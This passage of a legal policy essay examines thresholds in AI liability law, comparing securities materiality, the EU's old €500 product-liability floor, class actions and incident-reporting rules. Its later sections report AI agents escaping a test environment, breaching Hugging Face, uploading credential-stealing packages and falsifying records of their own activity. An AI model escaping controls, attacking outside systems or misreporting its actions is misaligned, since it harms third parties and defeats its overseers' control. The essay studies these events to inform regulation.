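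Because the materiality test depends on context, a company gains nothing by keeping a misstatement at 4.9 percent to stay under a 5 percent cutoff. But someone has to apply the test each time. The food company Sara Lee sent the SEC a 13-page reply to justify its treatment of a $12 million correction, and lawsuits cost far more than such a reply. None of the three Supreme Court decisions settled whether the investors should be paid. TSC and Basic went back to the lower courts, Basic almost ten years after the merger, and the Matrixx ruling only let the suit proceed. Most disputes will be cheaper, because cases that reach the Supreme Court are unusually hard and later litigants benefit from the answers. But materiality will still often need a trial, since the Court left it mainly to juries.

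The accounting studies also suggest that a contextual test is harder to game only if someone independent applies it. Companies usually decide whether their own errors are material, and the SEC seldom objects. In a lawsuit a judge or jury decides, so Thompson's results would be a poor guide to a contextual threshold in AI liability. They are more relevant to how developers might treat a reporting duty that depended on their own judgment of an incident's severity.

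The 1999 bulletin uses 5 percent as a starting assumption that other facts can overturn. An AI statute could treat 100 deaths the same way. Strict liability would normally begin there, but a court could apply it after 80 deaths or refuse it after 110 if the circumstances justified it. Like a rule that covers near misses, this would make the threshold less abrupt, because victims just below it could still argue for strict liability. But the parties would argue about circumstances in nearly every serious case, including many that a fixed number would have settled.

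A vague threshold also suits a duty to disclose better than a right to compensation. Under securities law, a company unsure whether a fact is material can publish it, and then nobody can sue over its omission. A developer has no similar option after an accident, and a family deciding whether to pay for expert witnesses needs to know which rule will apply.

### Information and injury

Materiality depends on how important the information is, not on how much anyone lost. An investor who loses her life savings after relying on an immaterial falsehood has no claim under Rule 10b-5. If the falsehood was material, someone who owned ten shares can sue on the same terms as a pension fund that owned a million. Investors don't have to show that a minimum number of people lost money, whereas families suing under the ARCH Act would have to show a minimum number of deaths.

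The Supreme Court kept the materiality threshold high mainly to stop managers from overwhelming shareholders with trivial information. That reason doesn't apply to injuries, because a lawsuit over one death doesn't make another death harder to understand. That leaves the cost of the lawsuits as the only comparable argument for excluding smaller injuries.

Materiality also depends on the company's size. A $5 million error may matter to investors in a small firm but not in a large one, and reports about Zicam mattered partly because Matrixx earned most of its revenue from it. AI statutes use the same $1 billion threshold whoever the victims are. Scaling the threshold to the victim's finances would fit the ARCH Act's concern about losses that people can't absorb, but courts would then have to examine those finances in each case.

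The comparison with securities law works best for duties to give information, such as incident reporting by AI developers. In both, the threshold determines what others learn, and trivial reports can overwhelm a regulator as easily as a shareholder. But the errors that companies had dismissed as immaterial turned out to predict the serious ones, which is a reason to collect some reports of small AI failures too.

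## What happens to small losses spread over many people?

Small AI failures can be early signs of larger ones, and they can also add up to a large loss. Suppose an AI agent that manages household bills pays two million electricity bills a day late, and each customer owes a $40 late fee. The fees total $80 million, but no customer has a reason to sue alone, because a claim of this size costs $30 to file in California's small claims court and the customer would probably also lose part of a working day.

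The total, $80 million, is 8 percent of the billion-dollar threshold in the current AI laws and bills, and far below the $500 million threshold in the vetoed SB 1047. At $40 each, the fees would reach $1 billion only if 25 million people were charged. If the developer could have prevented the error for $5 million a year, it saves that money and pays nothing for the losses unless some other law makes it pay.

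### Harm that doesn't count however large it gets

The late fees might not count towards a threshold at all, because they are purely financial losses. Several recent AI failures also cost people only money. In April 2025, users of the coding tool Cursor were being logged out when they switched computers. The company's AI support agent wrongly told them that each subscription covered only one device, and some cancelled their $20-a-month subscriptions before the company apologised.

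In December 2025 Consumer Reports and the campaign group Groundwork Collaborative reported that shoppers on the grocery delivery service Instacart saw different prices for the same item at the same time, in tests run with AI pricing software. The highest price was up to 23 percent above the lowest. Instacart said the tests were random and ended them that month. It is debatable whether this was harm, since some shoppers paid less than they otherwise would have. Companies can also assign such losses to customers in advance. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that the bank JPMorgan leaves the client to bear the losses of its AI agent.

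Other diffuse harms are hard to value in money. In May 2025 a federal judge let an age discrimination claim against Workday, whose software screens job applicants, go forward as a nationwide collective action. Workday, which denies that its tools discriminate, had told the court that employers using them rejected 1.1 billion applications in the period at issue. It is hard to say what an applicant has lost when the loss is a 2 percent chance of a job.

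In January 2026, users of the social network X were asking its chatbot, Grok, to undress women in photographs. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok had produced about three million sexualised images in eleven days. The injuries were distress, invasion of privacy and damage to reputation. None of these appears to be covered harm under SB 53 or the ARCH Act, so even three million images could count as zero harm under both.

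Losses that accumulate slowly create a separate problem. Under SB 53's single-incident rule, a court could treat each late payment as its own incident, the largest causing a $40 loss. The ARCH Act is more generous because it totals losses over twelve months, but losses spread over a longer period can still fall below its threshold. If the bill-paying agent caused $1.2 billion in losses at a steady rate over eighteen months, only $800 million would count in any twelve-month period.

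Senator Marsha Blackburn released a broader American proposal, the Trump America AI Act, as a discussion draft in March 2026. Developers would face claims for financial harm, reputational injury and psychological anguish as well as physical damage, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026). The draft's wording would cover most of these cases, but someone would still have to find it worthwhile to bring them.

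### The €500 floor in European product law

For four decades, European law set a minimum loss for some product liability claims. The 1985 Product Liability Directive, an EU law that each member state had to write into its own national law, made producers strictly liable for defective products, but it covered property damage only above €500. Death and injury had no minimum. Victims below the threshold kept any claim that national law offered for carelessness or breach of contract. The ARCH Act also applies a stricter rule above a threshold and preserves other claims below it, but its threshold is about two million times higher.

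The European floor, though, applied to each victim's loss, while the American figures apply to all victims' losses combined. A defect that destroyed €600 of furniture in one flat met the European threshold, but the $40 late fee would meet neither.

The floor was meant to keep minor cases out of court. France and Greece left it out of their national laws, and the European Commission took each of them to the EU's Court of Justice. In *Commission of the European Communities v French Republic* (2002), France argued that the floor denied victims access to a court, treated both consumers and producers unequally, and amounted to a complete exemption from liability, which French public policy forbids. It also pointed out that the Commission itself had begun asking whether to abolish the floor.

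The Court ruled against both countries on the same day in April 2002, mainly because the directive harmonised the law completely, so a state could not protect consumers better than the directive did. In the Greek case, the judges also answered the complaint about access, reasoning that legislators had chosen the floor "to avoid an excessive number of actions" and that victims of minor damage could still sue under ordinary law (Court of Justice, *Judgment of the Court (Fifth Chamber) of 25 April 2002*, 2002).

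That answer is legally sound but of little practical help. Someone with a ruined €200 carpet had to prove that the manufacturer was careless, which is the expensive part of most cases, and had less to gain than anyone whose loss was large enough that they didn't have to prove it.

### Why the EU dropped it

The Commission's later reviews found little good evidence about the floor. Its researchers could trace only 798 product liability claims in the courts of all the member states between 2000 and 2016, a count they knew was incomplete. According to their information, in four out of five cases people claimed no compensation because the damage was below €500. The Commission also concluded that the floor had merely moved lawsuits from one legal basis to another, since industry groups had argued that consumers could always use contract or tort law. But if most people claimed nothing, the floor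 did reduce litigation, by leaving them with the loss.

The floor also worked differently from country to country. In most, a consumer with €800 of damage recovered all €800 because the claim exceeded €500. In several others, including Germany, France and Spain, courts deducted the €500 and awarded €300. Romanian officials complained that a uniform figure excluded more losses in poorer countries. In 2020 consumer goods cost more than two and a half times as much in Denmark as in Romania, so more of what a Romanian household owned was worth less than €500. The AI thresholds would have a similar effect within one country, because far more homes must be damaged in a poor county than in a rich one to reach $1 billion.

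By then the EU had also passed a law that lets consumer organisations sue on behalf of many people at once, including for product liability. Because that procedure was created for small claims, it made little sense to exclude them.

The replacement directive, the European Parliament and Council's *Liability for defective products* (2024), has no minimum for property damage. It also defines software, including AI systems, as a product, while American courts have left that question open. Neither contracts nor national law can limit the producer's liability to an injured person.

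Removing the minimum loss for a claim would help little if a €200 claim still required €20,000 of expert evidence. Under the new rules, a defendant must disclose relevant evidence once the claim is plausible, and if the defendant doesn't, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court also presumes a defect after an obvious malfunction in normal use. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant only has to show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. The defendant can rebut all of these presumptions.

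Parliament had wanted a new €1,000 minimum for claims over lost data, to limit excessive litigation, according to the European Parliament's *New Product Liability Directive*. The final text has no such minimum, but it excludes data used even partly for work and gives the same reason. The directive therefore limits these claims by the type of data instead of the size of the loss. A freelance photographer who loses €30,000 worth of pictures recovers nothing under it, while a parent can claim €60 for the cost of restoring family photographs.

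The directive also doesn't create liability for purely financial loss, privacy infringements or discrimination on their own. The table compares how the directive and the American thresholds treat diffuse harms.

| Diffuse harm | Counts towards the American thresholds? | Covered by the 2024 directive? | Other law that may apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small damage to belongings | Yes, if the AI caused it in a way the text covers | Yes, from the first euro | Negligence |
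| Deleted personal files | Probably in California, where property includes intangible property | Yes, unless used for work | Contract |
| Money lost through an error | Doubtful | No | Contract, consumer protection |
| Distress without a recognised illness | No | No | Data protection, if misuse of data caused it |
| Loss of privacy | No | No | Data protection, biometric privacy |
| Damage to reputation | No | No | Defamation |
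| Discrimination | No | No | Equality and employment law |

So the European rules wouldn't cover the late fees either. The EU removed the minimum without extending the directive to the kinds of loss that AI agents seem most likely to cause in small amounts. A separate AI Liability Directive, proposed in 2022, would have made it easier to prove claims under national fault-based law, which does cover some of those losses, but the Commission withdrew it in 2025. In Jahangir (2026), *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament, discusses the gaps left by the withdrawal. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that Parliament's centrist parties were divided that October over whether to bring such rules back.

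### How far the member states have got

The new rules apply to products that reach the market from 9 December 2026. The 1985 directive, including its minimum-loss floor, continues to apply to older products, so two people with the same €300 loss may have different rights because one company released its software a month earlier. Lawyers will probably argue about when an update to a constantly changing AI model creates a new product.

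Many countries will miss the deadline. In late summer, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported that three member states had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve had draft laws, seven were at an early stage and five had made no visible progress. France was among the seven, and Greece, which had once gone to court rather than adopt the floor, was among the five. Germany's parliament was due to vote on 8 October, according to Hausding's *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), and the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026) announced that week that the law had passed. Austria's government had still not sent a bill to parliament on 4 December, according to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026).

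The delay matters to individuals because a directive binds states, not companies. A consumer in a country that is late in implementing the directive would normally have to rely on the old national law, which judges would interpret in line with the directive as far as the old law's wording allowed. A €500 floor written into a statute leaves judges little room to do this.

### Damages for distress over personal data

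From 2017, Austria's postal company used an algorithm to estimate which political parties people were likely to support. One man, who had not agreed to this, learned that it had linked him to a particular party. The company had not passed the information on, but he claimed €1,000 for the great upset, loss of confidence and feeling of exposure he said he had felt. Austria's supreme court asked whether distress had to reach a certain seriousness before he was entitled to compensation under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law.

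In *Österreichische Post*, the Court of Justice ruled that harm need not reach a minimum level of seriousness to qualify for compensation under the GDPR. Its press release, *Mere infringement of the GDPR does not give rise to a right* (2023), gives two reasons. The GDPR sets no minimum, and one invented by judges would vary from court to court. Claimants must still prove that the infringement caused actual damage, and national law determines the amount.

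Later awards have mostly been small. In November 2024 Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled on a leak of data from 533 million Facebook accounts. It held that merely losing control of one's data can be damage, and suggested that about €100 might be appropriate. In January 2025 the EU's General Court ordered the Commission to pay €400 to a German man because one of its websites had sent his IP address to Meta, Facebook's owner, in the United States. A court in Leipzig awarded a larger sum, €5,000, in July 2025 to a user whom Meta had tracked across other websites. The EU's Court of Justice has also accepted that an apology can sometimes be enough.

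A hundred euros is usually too little to sue over, but the Facebook leak affected about six million people in Germany, and at €100 each the total would be €600 million. Removing the minimum severity of harm therefore makes a company's potential bill depend almost entirely on how many people claim. Companies can tolerate that uncertainty as long as few people claim.

### Suing together in the United States

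In the United States, the usual way to recover a $40 loss is a class action. The late-fee customers have a good case for one, because a single error caused every loss and the company's records show who paid. But most of them will have accepted terms of service, which may require each customer to bring a separate claim before a private arbitrator instead of a court.

The Supreme Court has upheld arbitration clauses that bar class actions, even for tiny claims. In *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011), a couple had been charged $30.22 in sales tax on a phone advertised as free. California law would have let them bring a class action despite the contract, but the Court held that a federal arbitration statute overrode that law. AT&T's clause was generous for its time. It promised at least $7,500 to a customer who won more than the company had offered. Justice Breyer's dissent quoted another judge's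 remark that "only a lunatic or a fanatic sues for $30". Two years later the Court enforced a clause against merchants for whom the expert evidence alone would have cost more than any of them could win.

Lawyers have used these clauses against the companies that wrote them by filing thousands of individual arbitrations at once. The company usually has to pay a fee for each one. Amazon stopped requiring customers to arbitrate in 2021, after more than 75,000 had filed claims, many of them over recordings made by its Alexa voice assistant. This tactic works best when a statute entitles each customer to a substantial sum. A law firm would be unlikely to sign up thousands of clients over $40 each.

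The ARCH Act's override of arbitration clauses would help only victims of catastrophic harm, whose claims are usually large enough to pursue individually. The customers with $40 losses, who have no practical way to recover their money without a class action, would still be bound by the clause. A provision that voided class-action waivers for small claims would help far more people and wouldn't need to depend on the number of casualties.

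A second limit concerns people whose harm is real but hasn't yet had consequences. TransUnion, a credit reporting company, used software that compared customers' names with a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers. Because the software checked only first and last names, it wrongly marked thousands of people as potential matches. Sergio Ramirez learned he was one of them when a car dealer refused to sell to him. He sued on behalf of a class of 8,185 people, and an appeals court reduced their award to about $40 million.

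In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the Supreme Court held 5–4 that only 1,853 of the 8,185 class members had suffered a concrete harm, because TransUnion had sent their reports to other businesses. The other 6,332 had a false label in a file that nobody outside the company had seen, so they could not claim damages in federal court, though state courts can sometimes hear such cases. The Austrian man's data hadn't left the postal company either, but in Europe his distress alone could support a claim. An AI system that silently scores millions of people as bad tenants or likely fraudsters would leave many victims in the same position as the 6,332.

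The late-fee customers would pass this test because each lost money, but many might never claim their share of a settlement. In the class settlements that Federal Trade Commission staff studied in 2019, the median claim rate was 9 percent, and the average weighted by the number of people was 4 percent. At 4 percent, 80,000 customers would collect $3.2 million of the $80 million. A settlement could avoid this by crediting accounts automatically, which is easy for a company with billing records.

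### Fixed sums and representative actions

Some statutes give each victim a fixed amount, known as statutory damages, without proof of loss. Illinois allows $1,000 for each careless violation of its biometric privacy law and $5,000 for each deliberate or reckless one. These fixed amounts make it worthwhile to sue over harms that have no price. When Illinois residents sued over Facebook's software for recognising faces in photographs, about 1.6 million of them received roughly $400 each.

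Copyright law has a similar rule, and it has led to a far larger payment from an AI developer than any injury suit so far. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a class action by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. The settlement paid about $3,000 for each of some 500,000 books, many times the price of a copy. The total exceeded the $1 billion catastrophe threshold in the AI bills, but none of those bills covers this kind of harm.

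When fixed sums are multiplied, the total can far exceed the harm. At $1,000 each, the late-fee customers would be owed $2 billion for $80 million of harm. The restaurant chain White Castle estimated that it might owe $17 billion to about 9,500 workers whose fingerprints it had scanned without proper consent, because each scan counted as a violation. Illinois changed its law in 2024 to allow only one recovery per person. A fixed sum also doesn't help if the company can't afford to pay it. The facial recognition company Clearview AI couldn't afford to pay its class in cash, so under a settlement approved in March 2025 it gave the class a 23 percent stake in the company, then worth about $52 million.

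Europe mostly avoids fixed damages and relies on representative actions, in which an approved consumer body sues for a group. These can be brought for breaches of the AI Act, the product liability rules and the GDPR, among other laws. They carry no punitive damages, and the loser usually pays the winner's costs, which discourages weak cases but also leaves less money to finance good ones. Each country decides whether victims must sign up to be included. Where they must, few will do so over a $40 loss, and the company will keep most of the money it would otherwise owe.

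### Regulators and attorneys general

A public official can sue over the total loss even if no victim is willing to sue. In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission, the main federal consumer protection agency, settled with Amazon over claims that it had enrolled people in its Prime subscription without proper consent. Amazon agreed to pay a $1 billion penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds. Many of the estimated 35 million customers were to receive up to $51 without filing anything.

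In that case, the FTC could rely on a specific statute on online subscriptions. In 2021 the Supreme Court removed the agency's main power to obtain refunds for unfair or deceptive conduct in general. The FTC can still seek refunds through a slower procedure, but it must eventually show that a reasonable company would have known its conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. Careless testing of an AI agent that then pays bills late would be unlikely to meet that standard, so the FTC might stop the practice without getting anyone's money back.

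State attorneys general often have broader powers to seek penalties and repayment, but the money they recover doesn't always reach the people affected. Texas sued Meta over the same face recognition software that Illinois residents had sued over, and settled in 2024 for $1.4 billion, more than twice what Meta paid in Illinois. The money went to the state, and Texans whose faces Meta had scanned received no cheques.

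An agency's enforcement priorities also change with its leadership, while people with a right to sue don't depend on the agency's decisions. In 2024 the FTC acted against Rytr, a company whose AI writing tool could generate fake customer reviews. A year later, under new leadership, it cancelled its order against the company, saying that the complaint hadn't shown a violation and that the order burdened AI innovation.

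### The case for leaving small harms alone

Some small losses aren't worth litigating. If preventing the late payments would cost the developer $100 million, it is cheaper for society to let two million people lose $40 each. Even under full liability, the developer wouldn't prevent them, since it would rather pay $80 million in damages than spend $100 million. The lawsuit would only add legal fees, which customers would pay through higher prices. People can also usually absorb one $40 loss, and a company that keeps causing such losses will lose customers.

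The Brussels think tank ECIPE, which opposed the European reform, warned in *Consequences of the revised product liability directive* that the changes would help American-style mass litigation develop in Europe and that nobody had worked out the economic effects. The German think tank cep, in its brief *Product Liability*, accepted that litigation might increase but counted the end of the €500 floor among the proposal's advantages. No one can yet say which think tank judged the risk better, because the new rules have not produced a case.

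The argument for leaving small losses uncompensated is strongest when they are rare, roughly equal and expensive to prevent. It is weak when a test costing $5 million would have prevented $80 million of harm, and weaker still when the same households lose $40 to one automated system after another. Market pressure also fails if customers never notice the loss, and shoppers in a pricing test, for example, wouldn't. Leaving such cases to regulators makes sense only if they can order repayment for careless errors, which the FTC mostly can't do at present.

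A minimum size for individual claims is easier to defend when another party can sue for the combined losses. The old €500 rule might have done little harm if consumer bodies had been able to add up the losses below it. A court could then have heard one case over two million late fees that were each too small to sue over.

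## Can something other than the size of the harm trigger the rule?

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had left a test environment and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been testing how well the models could exploit vulnerable software. Hugging Face had announced the attack five days before OpenAI's disclosure. Booth (2026), in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, reports that Hugging Face went to the local police before it knew whose models were responsible. Booth calls the breach serious but its immediate consequences limited, and adds that the same behaviour inside a hospital or a power grid could have been much worse.

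The breach caused no physical damage and came nowhere near 50 casualties or $1 billion in losses, but observers called it the first real case of a developer losing control of a model in the way researchers had long feared. Days later, Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations during cybersecurity tests (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026, *AI Gone Rogue*). A rule triggered only by large harm would not apply to any of these events.

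### Why California did not require a report

SB 53, as published on Counsel Stack, requires frontier developers to report four kinds of "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services.

| Critical safety incident | Did the Hugging Face breach qualify? |
|---|---|
| Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or copies them, and death or bodily injury results | No, because it injured nobody |
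| A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm | No, because the harm was far below the threshold |
| The developer loses control of a model, and death or bodily injury results | No, because it injured nobody |
| A model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Arguable |

The fourth kind excludes deception during a test designed to elicit it. Some of the agents falsified records of their own activity, and the exclusion might not apply because OpenAI's test measured hacking skills. But the developer has to decide whether the behaviour shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The Institute for Law and AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* argues that no developer can make that judgment with confidence. The model must also have been trained with more than 10^26 operations, and public data doesn't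 show whether the internal model mainly responsible for the breach was.

Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state concluded the breach did not meet the reporting threshold. The gap was partly deliberate. A September 2025 California State Assembly committee analysis notes that changes to the bill narrowed some incident categories to those that "actually result in harm". Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, now says the governor should have accepted the earlier bill. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 that August.

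### Why OpenAI reported it in Europe

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises them. An incident is serious if it directly or indirectly leads to

- a death or serious harm to a person's health,
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure,
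- a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, or
- serious harm to property or the environment.

This definition sets no numerical threshold, but it fits the breach poorly. Legislators wrote it for AI systems, meaning products set up for a particular use, and did not adapt it when they added rules for the underlying models. Only its harm-to-property category could plausibly cover the breach, and property here seems to mean physical objects.

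The Commission has tried to close the gap with guidelines that also count serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks. The code of practice that OpenAI signed requires a report when a model's involvement leads to such a breach. Neither binds a court. In addition, the Act covers only models on the EU market, and OpenAI did not intend to release the internal model. However, agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released on July 9 during the incident, also took part. LawAI considers Sol's involvement the more natural trigger and argues that a proper report then had to cover the internal model too.

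OpenAI reported the Hugging Face breach to the AI Office. It did not report that in May 2026 its agents flooded RubyGems, a registry of software for the Ruby programming language, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. LawAI suggests that uncertainty about what the Act covers may be part of the reason. OpenAI may also have been more willing to report the Hugging Face breach because it was disclosing it publicly anyway and had little to lose by telling the regulator. OpenAI hasn't said whether it reported a June breach of an Australian government health portal.

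### What an unreported breach means for victims

These are reporting rules, and neither entitles a victim to compensation. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* notes that when Wiener announced the amendments that created SB 53's approach, he ended one message with "No liability".

Reporting still affects who can sue, because a victim needs to know whom to sue. Hugging Face could see that something had attacked it, but without a disclosure it could have sued only an unknown hacker. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) discusses safeguard coverage in internal evaluations and links to a technical report and to an investigation by the evaluator METR. Any lawyer trying to prove carelessness would start with these documents. In May, a Ruby programmer whose credentials had been stolen had nothing comparable.

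A broader reporting duty might not help that programmer. SB 53's reporting section, also on Counsel Stack, exempts incident reports from California's public records law, and the public sees only anonymised annual totals. According to LawAI, a report need only include when the incident happened, why it qualifies for reporting, whether the model was in internal use and a brief account of events. A plaintiff can usually demand the developer's own files once a lawsuit is under way, but must first identify the developer.

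### Claims the breached company could bring

Hugging Face's likely losses are the cost of investigating the breach and securing its systems again. Those losses are purely financial, so a negligence claim is doubtful, although the company could argue that damage to its data is property damage.

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, is a better fit. It makes hacking a crime and also lets victims sue. To sue, a victim must usually have lost at least $5,000 within a year, including the cost of responding to the attack. That threshold is 200,000 times lower than the $1 billion in the AI bills, and it doesn't apply if the hack injured someone or threatened public safety.

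Intent is the harder problem, because a CFAA violation generally requires that someone intentionally gained access. The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) says that a person who knowingly did what the models did would be committing a crime, but that the question is more complex when nobody directed the agent. LawAI thinks prosecutors have a plausible argument and should test it in court. It also wants Congress to extend the statute to developers who recklessly cause unauthorised access through an agent.

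Rutherford (2026), in *OpenAI breach puts every AI agent deployer on notice*, reports that Ilia Kolochenko, an attorney at a security company, thinks existing law already makes whoever deployed the agent responsible. California's ban on blaming an AI's autonomy supports this view, but it wouldn't prove that anyone at OpenAI intended the access. British law has a similar gap. In *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face*, Mishcon de Reya asks whether negligently or recklessly releasing a system that can cause real cyber harm should be an offence.

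### Five other ways to draw the line

The table applies five alternatives to the Hugging Face breach and to the boiler accident, this time with 120 deaths. The first row gives the ARCH Act's threshold for comparison.

| What triggers the rule | Hugging Face breach | Boiler accident, 120 deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 100 deaths or $1 billion | No effect | Applies once a family proves 100 deaths |
| An observable event, such as an autonomous cyberattack | Applies | Applies from the break-in, before anyone dies |
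| A near miss | Applies, as a near miss for something worse | Applies only if someone notices the break-in in time |
| A judgment based on all the circumstances | Arguable | Applies |
| Liability that rises with the total harm | Almost no effect | Applies in full |
| A line that decides who enforces | The company sues for itself | The families sue, and the state can investigate |

### Events that count whether or not harm follows

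The institute proposes rewriting SB 53's definition around observable events. Developers would have to report when someone gains access to, alters or copies unreleased model weights, when a model circumvents its developer's controls or carries out an autonomous cyberattack, and when critical infrastructure is damaged or disrupted. None of these would require harm to a person. A single death, serious injury or substantial property loss would also count if the model materially contributed to it through one of SB 53's catastrophic-risk routes. The duty would cover all of a frontier developer's general-purpose models, including those trained with fewer than 10^26 operations.

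Under this definition, the Hugging Face breach is reportable. In the boiler accident, the duty to report would begin when the agent broke into the manufacturer's servers. If the developer noticed and reported the break-in before the cold weather, the manufacturer might have time to switch the carbon monoxide shutoffs back on.

The drawback is the number of reports. If a developer ran a million test sessions a year, and in one of every thousand a model got around a control without affecting anyone outside the company, the developer would have to file 1,000 reports a year, and the few that mattered would be easy to miss. A legislature could limit this problem by requiring immediate reports only when a model reaches someone else's systems and letting developers group the rest into a quarterly summary. Developers could also avoid reporting by not looking for incidents, so LawAI would add a duty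 to maintain reasonable procedures for detecting them.

California's officials have moved in the same direction, though less specifically. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which Governor Newsom issued on September 18, told a state agency to recommend changes to safety law, including an updated incident definition covering "a range of loss-of-control incidents". It created no enforceable rights. The resulting report proposes broader incident reporting and a state power to order an emergency shutdown, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). On December 1 Newsom said that four lawmakers had drafted bills. Wolffe's *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI* (2026) reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work for "full incident reporting". The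 legislature has not yet changed SB 53's definition.

"Loss of control" is a weaker trigger than a list of events because people disagree about what it means. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique of a proposed federal framework, objects that there is no agreed method for evaluating loss of control. A developer can establish whether its agent entered another company's server, but would find it much harder to establish whether it had lost control of an agent that did most of what its user wanted.

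A legislature could also make liability depend on an observable event. For example, a developer might be strictly liable for any harm its model causes by breaking into someone else's computer. Hugging Face would then recover its costs without proving carelessness or intent. So would each boiler family, whether one person had died or 120, and no family would have to prove anything about the deaths of strangers. This would give victims more than Ramakrishnan's proposal, which would merely let them reach a jury when a model's behaviour resembles a crime.

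Such a rule would help only victims whose harm happened in the listed way. The families from the hospital outage would gain nothing, because the agent was working inside a network it had permission to use. Developers would object that strict liability for escapes makes it expensive to test dangerous skills, and that regulators want more of that testing. The objection is serious if developers respond by testing less, but they could also respond by testing behind better barriers, which is the purpose of the rule.

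### Near misses

A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but didn't. Wei and Heim's *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* counts near misses as incidents. But almost any software fault could have caused harm in some imaginable circumstances. LawAI addresses this problem differently for Europe and California. For Europe, it would count a near miss that indicates a material increase in the systemic risk a model poses. For California, it would require developers to report near misses and any other incident that they themselves believe bears materially on public safety, public health or national security.

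The California version avoids one kind of legal uncertainty, since a developer knows what it believes. But enforcing it means proving what people inside the company thought, and managers who don't want to report an incident can avoid writing their opinions down. It works best as a supplement to a list of observable events, covering incidents the drafters didn't anticipate.

Near-miss reports could be very useful to later victims. If the developer had reported an earlier, harmless break-in by the same agent, the boiler families could use the report to show that the developer knew of the danger. Developers would be reluctant to file such reports for the same reason. The near miss itself gives nobody a claim for damages, except under proposals such as Weil's to add punitive damages to smaller accidents.

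Aviation deals with this by protecting people who report. LawAI suggests a similar safe harbour for Europe, or a milder promise that regulators will treat developers who report everything as acting in good faith. Under the EU code, reporting already doesn't count as admitting wrongdoing. The protection should cover only penalties. If it also kept the reported facts out of lawsuits, the regulator would learn more, but the boiler families would lose some of their best evidence. American law keeps the federal accident board's conclusions about a plane crash out of damages suits, but courts generally admit the investigators' factual findings. Courts could treat AI reports the same way.

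### A judgment instead of a number

Europe already has a contextual test, under which a developer must decide whether a cybersecurity breach is "serious". LawAI finds signs of seriousness in the Hugging Face breach that are unrelated to the size of the loss. The models bypassed controls meant to isolate them from the internet and from each other, and 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents involved joined the attack.

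A test based on something other than the size of the harm can cover a dangerous event that did little damage, which a count of deaths cannot. But OpenAI reported one incident in 2026 and left out another that involved attempted credential theft. In American securities law, a vague test pushes companies to disclose, because investors can sue over omissions. Nobody can sue a developer for failing to tell the AI Office about an incident, so a vague test gives the developer room to stay silent.

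In a liability rule, a court would apply the test, which would mainly disadvantage victims of small accidents. The boiler family, for example, has a $3 million claim, an 80 percent chance of proving causation and a 50 percent chance of proving carelessness. Suppose the family could avoid proving carelessness by persuading the court that the accident was grave enough, and that this argument costs an extra $150,000. A lawyer who receives a third of the award would gain from making the argument only if it had more than a 37.5 percent chance of success. After 120 deaths, the chance would be far higher. After one death, it would probably be lower, so no lawyer would be willing to argue for the easier rule even though the family had a theoretical right to it.

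### Liability that rises with the harm

Another way to remove the jump at the hundredth death is to phase in the stricter rule. Suppose a family that can't prove carelessness recovers 1 percent of its loss for each death in the accident, up to the full amount at 100 deaths. If each claim is worth $3 million, 99 families would each receive $2.97 million, about $294 million in total, and 100 families would receive $300 million. The hundredth death would therefore cost the developer about $6 million. Under the ARCH Act's threshold, it would raise what the developer owes families who can't prove carelessness from nothing to $300 million.

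On a sliding scale, neither side would have much reason to fight over one uncertain death at the threshold, but disputes over the count would spread to every other accident. With a fixed threshold, it doesn't matter whether 40 people died or 41. On a sliding scale, the 41st death adds $30,000 to each of the other 40 claims, and a family that settled early would have accepted too little if the count later rose. The legislature could use wide bands, such as a quarter of the loss from 25 deaths and half from 50, but the amount families recover would still jump at the start of each band, though by less than at a single threshold.

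Under a sliding scale, small accidents would still be cheap for developers. A developer would pay $30,000 for a single death if the family couldn't prove carelessness. If Hugging Face had lost $2 million and the scale for property damage ran up to $1 billion, it would recover 0.2 percent, or $4,000. The sliding scale improves the incentives around a severity threshold, but developers would still owe little for a dangerous event that happened to cause little harm.

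### A line that decides who enforces

A threshold could also determine who brings the case without removing anyone's claim. In the most obvious version, victims would sue over smaller accidents and the state would take over above 50 or 100 casualties. In the boiler accident, a public authority could investigate once, so that 120 families wouldn't each have to pay for the same evidence. The institute's proposals for California would help by letting the emergency services office compel records and testimony and publish its findings, and by requiring developers to preserve evidence of an incident for five years.

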